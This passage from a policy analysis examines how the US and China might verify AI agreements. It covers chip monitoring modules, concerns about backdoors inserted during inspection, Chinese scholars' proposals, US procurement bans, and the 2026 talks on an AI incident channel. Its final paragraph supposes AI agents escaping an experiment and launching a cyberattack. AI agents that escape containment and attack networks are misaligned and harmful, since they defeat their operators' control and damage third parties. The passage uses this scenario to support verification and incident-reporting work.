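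Under the H200 rules, the United States had sole custody of the chips shortly before delivery. A treaty could avoid this by barring the installation of any module that foreign inspectors had taken away to examine, as Tolk recommends for inspection equipment. China would then have no reason to fear that inspectors had added a backdoor during the examination.

Few H200s seem to have reached China. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said in May 2026 that none had reportedly arrived, because China restricted purchases. In November, Bessent attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By then Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips. Security fears and industrial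 policy both gave China reason to refuse them, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Fudan University also objects to the terms of the sale, arguing that if China accepted one-sided testing, it would be recognising American authority over the rules of the supply chain. It expects China to avoid building important computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that seem "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure". A monitor required as a condition of buying American chips would face both objections. A reciprocal monitor would avoid the complaint about one-sidedness, but China would still want to control its supply.

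### What Chinese officials and scholars say about verification

The Chinese government does not seem to have taken a public position on how to verify an AI agreement. Its statements in 2026 concern dialogue and general principles. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the new dialogue with Washington partly as a way to make AI beneficial and widely available, according to a Chinese report of his press conference. In November, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). These statements neither commit China to a monitor nor rule one out.

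Chinese scientists have gone further, most visibly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University founded with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At Venice in September 2024, the participants called for research into ways for states to check each other's claims about safety and large training runs, and listed mechanisms on AI chips among the possible methods. This is probably the clearest Chinese support for verification hardware, although the signatories did not speak for their governments.

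The group's latest statement, from an April 2026 meeting in London, is less ambitious. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR (2026), published it in both languages. It calls on leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. It also calls on governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing before release, under a "legal compact" and not only voluntary promises. It does not mention treaty verification or monitoring hardware.

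The London statement focuses on criminals, terrorists and other non-state attackers. Both governments want to stop these groups, so they can cooperate without first proving their own restraint. But if they agreed to limit their own AI training, each would have a reason to cheat.

Scholars of international relations are more cautious about verification. Sun Chenghao discusses AI in nuclear weapons systems in *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. He says these systems are too sensitive for mutual transparency in the near term, and that mistrust and the difficulty of verification make talks even harder. He recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

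Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests in the same collection that the two countries might eventually share limited information about the testing and validation of military AI. He also proposes a narrow task for an incident channel, which would be to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, contained, disguised or still spreading. It would not try to assign blame while the event was going on. Each side would send a few agreed facts:

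- when the incident happened and which sectors it affected
- how confident the sender was about who had caused it
- any signs that somebody had disguised its origin
- what the sender had done to contain it

Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, makes the proposal closest to a shared technical system. AI tools in each country would label the images and video they produced, so that people in the other country could see where the material came from and whether anyone had edited it. Each country would keep control of its own tools, so a government that wanted to deceive the other could omit or falsify the labels, much as it could falsify reports from a module it controlled.

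These scholars take part in unofficial talks with Americans, and their ideas may well reach officials. But none of them suggests putting a module that foreigners can read in a Chinese data centre, or mentions Trusted Computing 3.0 as a model for one.

### Would Washington accept Chinese modules?

American companies also accept the basic form, since Google and Microsoft both use separate chips to check their servers. If endorsement at home were enough, the United States would have no objection to a Chinese-made module in an American data centre. Several American rules suggest that it would object strongly:

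- Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act stops federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei and certain other Chinese companies. Agencies also may not contract with firms that use such equipment as a substantial or essential part of their systems.
- From December 2027 another law will stop agencies from buying certain electronics that contain chips from SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, and two other Chinese manufacturers.
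- A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology from companies under the control of a "foreign adversary". The department counts China as one.

No federal rule seems to bar every Chinese-made component from private data centres. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the government, so they have a strong reason to avoid equipment that section 889 covers, which would probably include a Huawei module that monitored network traffic. The Commerce Department could try to block other Chinese modules under the executive order.

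CSIS reports that American rules in effect since March 2026 ban Chinese and Russian software from connected vehicles. Officials worry that Chinese law could oblige carmakers to give the state the locations, camera images and other sensitive data that cars collect. That concern would be stronger for a module that could read an AI company's servers.

These rules restrict what Americans buy and install, so they do not directly stop the US government from accepting reports from a Chinese-made module in China. Whether it would accept them depends on whether American officials would believe them. If Chinese law could require a carmaker to hand over data, officials would probably suspect that it could also require a module's maker to falsify the module's reports.

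The United States has preferred evidence it controls. It wanted to test the H200 on its own soil, and the Chip Security Act relies on American companies to report where their chips are. But both policies are about American products, and Washington would not have the same authority over a Chinese chip in a Chinese server. The United States might still accept a Chinese-made monitor on terms like those for the Russian-built plutonium instrument, with an agreed design and a way for Americans to test it.

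If each country made the modules for its own data centres, neither would have to install the other's hardware. This would avoid most of the American restrictions and suit the Chinese doctrine, but it is the arrangement that gives the verifier the least assurance.

### What the two governments have discussed

The US–China dialogue on AI began in Geneva in May 2024 and then stalled. Trump and Xi revived it at their summit in Beijing on 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to start government talks on AI. CSIS noted soon after the summit that Washington had issued no similar statement, although Trump had spoken of possible joint "guardrails". Bessent talked of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors.

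The next proposal was more specific. On 20 September, Bessent suggested an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced an agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. They agreed to:

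- establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI
- hold the next exchange in November, or by November in the American version
- open a communication channel for AI incidents

Bessent said in a November speech that the United States also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the countries were still setting up the incident channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

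Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news outlet, Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits on the technology, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions. It is unclear whether officials held the promised November exchange as a separate meeting.

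The public accounts of these meetings do not mention verification or monitoring hardware. The commitment on military decisions comes with no announced way to check it, and a TPCM could not check it, because it cannot detect whether a human made a decision or merely approved a program's suggestion. Hardware came up mainly as a trade dispute. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

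VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that specialists expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notified the other. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

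An incident channel could eventually create a use for domestically controlled modules. Suppose the United States traced a cyberattack to AI agents in a Chinese data centre, and China wanted to show that the agents had escaped from an experiment and that it had shut them down. Signed records from Chinese modules could support its account, and American investigators could compare them with traces of the attack on their own networks. The records would not have to convince a sceptical inspector by themselves, and China could decide which to share. Sharing records after an incident would fall far short of letting a foreign government rely on the modules all year, but it would give both countries some experience of using the records as evidence.
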